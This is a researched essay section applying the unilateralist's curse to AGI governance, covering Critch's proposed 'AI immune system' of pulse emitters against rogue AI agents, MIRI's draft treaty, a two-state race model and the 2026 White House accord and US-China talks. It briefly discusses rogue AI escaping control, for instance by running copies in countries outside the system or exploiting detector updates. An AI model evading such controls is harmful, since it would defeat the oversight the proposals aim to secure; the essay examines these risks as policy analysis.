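The bottom row of the table is the spoiler case. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

A similar problem arises in the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a resolution is good, with V* = +1, and all five judge it honestly, there is still a 58% chance that at least one vetoes it. In the Council's early years the Soviet Union often blocked applications for membership. More recently the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Bostrom and colleagues presume that some vetoes serve national interests, but think others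 may reflect real disagreement about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would obstruct peace talks.

Members can correct for this just as unilateralists can. With five members, the decision threshold changes from 1.13 to −1.13, and each member vetoes a resolution only if its estimate is below −1.13. The chance that someone blocks a good resolution then falls from 58% to 8%, while a harmful one passes 5% of the time.

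A treaty against building AGI combines the curse and the spoiler case. Suppose building is harmful, so a treaty to stop it would be good. A builder that overrates building will refuse to sign and will build. If the treaty needs all five builders to sign, it therefore fails 58% of the time, which is also how often at least one of them builds without a treaty. A ban that binds only those who consent leaves each builder with the choice it already had. A majority vote would cut the chance of failure to 3%, but only if the builders that lose the vote obey it.

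### Critch's pivotal process

Critch opposes unilateral pivotal acts but still wants humanity to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, his example of a better future is an "AI immune system". The whole internet becomes much more secure, including satellites and connected household devices, and a network of non-nuclear devices can emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it. Critch asks readers to assume that the system would work, since he is writing about how to reach such an outcome.

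He thinks a process is safer because it changes the world in pieces instead of all at once. He also thinks it is easier, because other companies and armed forces would not see a single laboratory preparing to overturn everything, and no laboratory would have to hire people willing to do so. He concedes that coordinating many institutions is usually harder than acting alone, and he does not predict that humanity will succeed.

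The process weakens the curse because nobody can complete it alone, but any state can leave the system incomplete by refusing to install it. If the immune system is good, with V* = +1, and each state decides for itself, the chance that all of them install it is 42% with five states and 3% with twenty. Whether this matters depends on how well a partial system works, and a rogue AI might run its copies in a country without the system.

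In reply, Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe the global dictatorship that would run the pulse emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and the violence it would inflict on countries that refused monitoring. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan might sound less frightening only because it was vaguer.

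Other commenters doubted that anyone could operate the system safely. One, who worked on hardware and software systems, thought that a non-nuclear pulse device would still need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile. The commenter asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, and suggested having people review each alert before anyone acted on it. Another commenter argued that an imprecise detector would either shut down harmless computers or miss rogue AIs. The commenter added that a precise detector would need regular updates as AI changed, and every update would give an attacker another opportunity to attack.

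The curse could also apply at the moment of firing. If five states each ran a detector and any one could fire across borders, the risk of a mistaken strike would depend mostly on the detector most prone to false alarms. Requiring three states to agree would make mistaken strikes rarer, but would give a fast-moving AI more time to act.

A defender of pivotal acts raised a different objection, that extra steps and committees slow down whichever project tries to be careful. The defender expected careful projects to be behind already and thought any unnecessary delay might let a reckless one finish first. This argument is strong when the joint body can delay only the careful builder, but weaker when it can delay everyone, because the reckless builder then loses time too.

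The two sides gave closer odds than one would expect from their arguments. One critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2% to 5%, and the defender gave pivotal processes the same range. The defender wanted people to discuss both openly. Another commenter thought the debate would make no progress until somebody described a process as concretely as others had described destroying the GPUs.

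### The builder outside the treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's researchers drafted an international treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about anyone else, the next closest actor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

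In the model, a treaty has to cover every builder. Suppose building is harmful (V* = −1) and four of five builders promise to go ahead only if all four agree. Those four will almost never go ahead by mistake, but the fifth still will 16% of the time. If two builders stay outside the treaty, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead rises to 29%.

Even these figures understate the risk, because they are calculated as if builders outside the treaty were no more optimistic than those that signed. Builders that are optimistic about AGI have a good reason not to sign. If the fifth builder has the most favourable estimate, the chance that somebody builds is still 58%, and the treaty has only removed competitors that might have built first.

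The signatories could try to stop the fifth builder by force. Like a builder planning a pivotal act, they would then have to decide whether leaving the others alone (q) is more dangerous than intervening (f). A group decides this better than one actor does. If an attack would be harmful (V* = −1), there is only a 1.4% chance that at least three of the four signatories would vote for it, but a 50% chance that at least one would attack if each could act alone.

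A vote does not make the attack less dangerous, and a nuclear-armed builder might retaliate just as hard against a coalition. States that join a treaty against AGI are also likely to be the ones that fear it most, so their vote will tend to put q too high, just as a vote among builders would favour building. An enforcing coalition should therefore ask states outside it for their estimates of the danger before it attacks.

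### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the fifteen articles of the draft agreement. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Signatories have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement by unanimity, and other countries join later.

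This rule makes it hard to approve a dangerous run. At V* = −1, the chance that both countries' inspectors wrongly approve one is 2.5%, compared with 29% if either could approve it alone. The rule also creates a 29% chance that one of them blocks a run that would have been good. People who think a mistaken run could kill everyone are right to prefer that error.

But unanimity also makes it harder to tighten a limit that is too loose, because there is the same 29% chance that one member wrongly refuses. The draft partly solves this. A technical body can update most definitions unless a Council member vetoes the change, and in an emergency its director can change important thresholds for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. The director can act alone only for a short time, so an unnecessary restriction does limited harm.

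The rules on force are riskier. If signatories have credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, they may impose sanctions and, after exhausting the alternatives, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. They can skip the alternatives in an emergency, but they have to explain themselves publicly. The Council reviews whether the attacks "were necessary, proportionate, and properly targeted", which suggests that its review can follow the attack. If so, the most alarmed signatory can decide for all of them, as when states sabotage rival AI projects. Requiring a Council vote beforehand would fix this, but the United States or China could then veto any action against itself, which would be worse.

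Any member can also leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year the technical body and the Council may act to ensure that the departing state can't go on to pursue superintelligence, and the state has to cooperate. But a superpower that refused would be hard to compel.

Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. The leader who most overestimates the others' cheating is the most likely to abandon the agreement. Besides catching cheats, inspections give every member the same evidence, which narrows the differences between their estimates.

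The draft's restrictions on AI research, its most controversial part, are meant to keep the number of possible builders small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs a run of 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Eventually ordinary consumer computers could be enough. Without limits on research, keeping the same protection would require monitoring more and more people.

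Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built an obedient superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Yudkowsky asks who would run the tracking system, and their answer is two rival governments that watch each other. This would restrain either government from acting alone, but it would do little for people in other countries if the two agreed. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for their draft doesn't exist, so it isn't close to adoption.

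### Would states choose a moratorium?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a much shorter proposal in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to the institute's polling, 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

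Under this rule, a large minority of scientists could keep the ban in place, and so could the public. The chance of approving a safe project depends heavily on what "broad" means. Suppose each of 100 scientists independently has an 84% chance of recognising that a project is safe. The project gets approval about 90% of the time if consensus means 80 of them, but only about 7% of the time if it means 90. The statement doesn't name anyone to count the scientists or to enforce the ban on countries that ignore it.

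Critics focus on those countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a response from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and said that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

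Roussel and colleagues answer with a model of two states that care only about themselves. Each chooses whether to pause or race. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and loss of control costs both states C. A further number, σ, measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. If the states are equally capable, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

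C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2 × 0.15) − 1

where B = 0.15/σ is the value of the speed gained by racing. Pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races when

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1) / (2 × 0.15) − 1

The table gives both limits for three cases that Roussel and colleagues consider.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C above which a state pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
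|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. The threshold for pausing falls when the winner gains less over the loser, or when the outcome is harder to predict. If one state has a large lead of 0.2 on the model's scale of capability, and the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

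This is a useful reply to the claim that states must always race, but the model defines "pause" oddly. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely. The model therefore describes competition between careful developers better than the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has only two players, and they expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

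The curse is one reason why, because each state acts on its own estimate of C, which may be wrong. The state that sees the least danger can therefore wreck a moratorium even if it is in every state's interest. Suppose the true cost is one standard error above the level at which states pause. The chance that at least one state underestimates it enough to race is 29% with two states and 58% with five. In the middle range, where pausing depends on trust, one state's mistake leads the other to race as well.

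Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates relations between states, but argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. However, most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. It includes the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary agreement. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but another law firm's account, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In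 The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that the controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the companies have since met members of the administration's AI task force, on 3 December. The companies have agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date.

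Nvidia mainly sells chips, but the other five signatories all develop advanced models: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord doesn't give any of them a say in whether another launches a model. Auditors check that a company's controls work, and a committee of that same company reads their reports. Each builder still decides for itself, so the accord is not a joint decision in the sense used in the table at the start of this section.

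Requiring approval from both a company's managers and a committee that judged the danger independently could still reduce mistakes. The chance that at least one of five companies wrongly launched at V* = −1 would fall from 58% to 12%, or to 28% if each committee's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with its managers' errors. The 12% and 28% figures assume that the committee can stop a launch. Baker Botts describes committees that review audits and enforce repairs, which may be a weaker power. Builders that haven't signed, including every Chinese company, don't face even this check.

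### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China began their own talks in the same month. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Before travelling to China that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

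Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

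The dialogue doesn't limit who may build AGI or let either country block the other's projects. It is a remedy that works by sharing information. If American and Chinese builders disagree about the danger because they have run different tests, comparing the tests could correct the more optimistic one. An incident channel could also stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The dialogue would do less about a race, since each government could learn that AI is dangerous and still fear falling behind.

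On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but mostly on sharing the technology with poorer countries, which would increase the number of possible builders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two countries still disagreed about AI chips and export controls, and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. A worldwide treaty like MIRI's draft would need the United States, so Trump's position is enough to block one for now.

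The talks do resemble the early stages of the path MIRI proposes towards its agreement. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can verify. Bessent did not list advance warning of training runs among the aims. That promise would be harder to make, because a side that learned the other was close to finishing could hurry.
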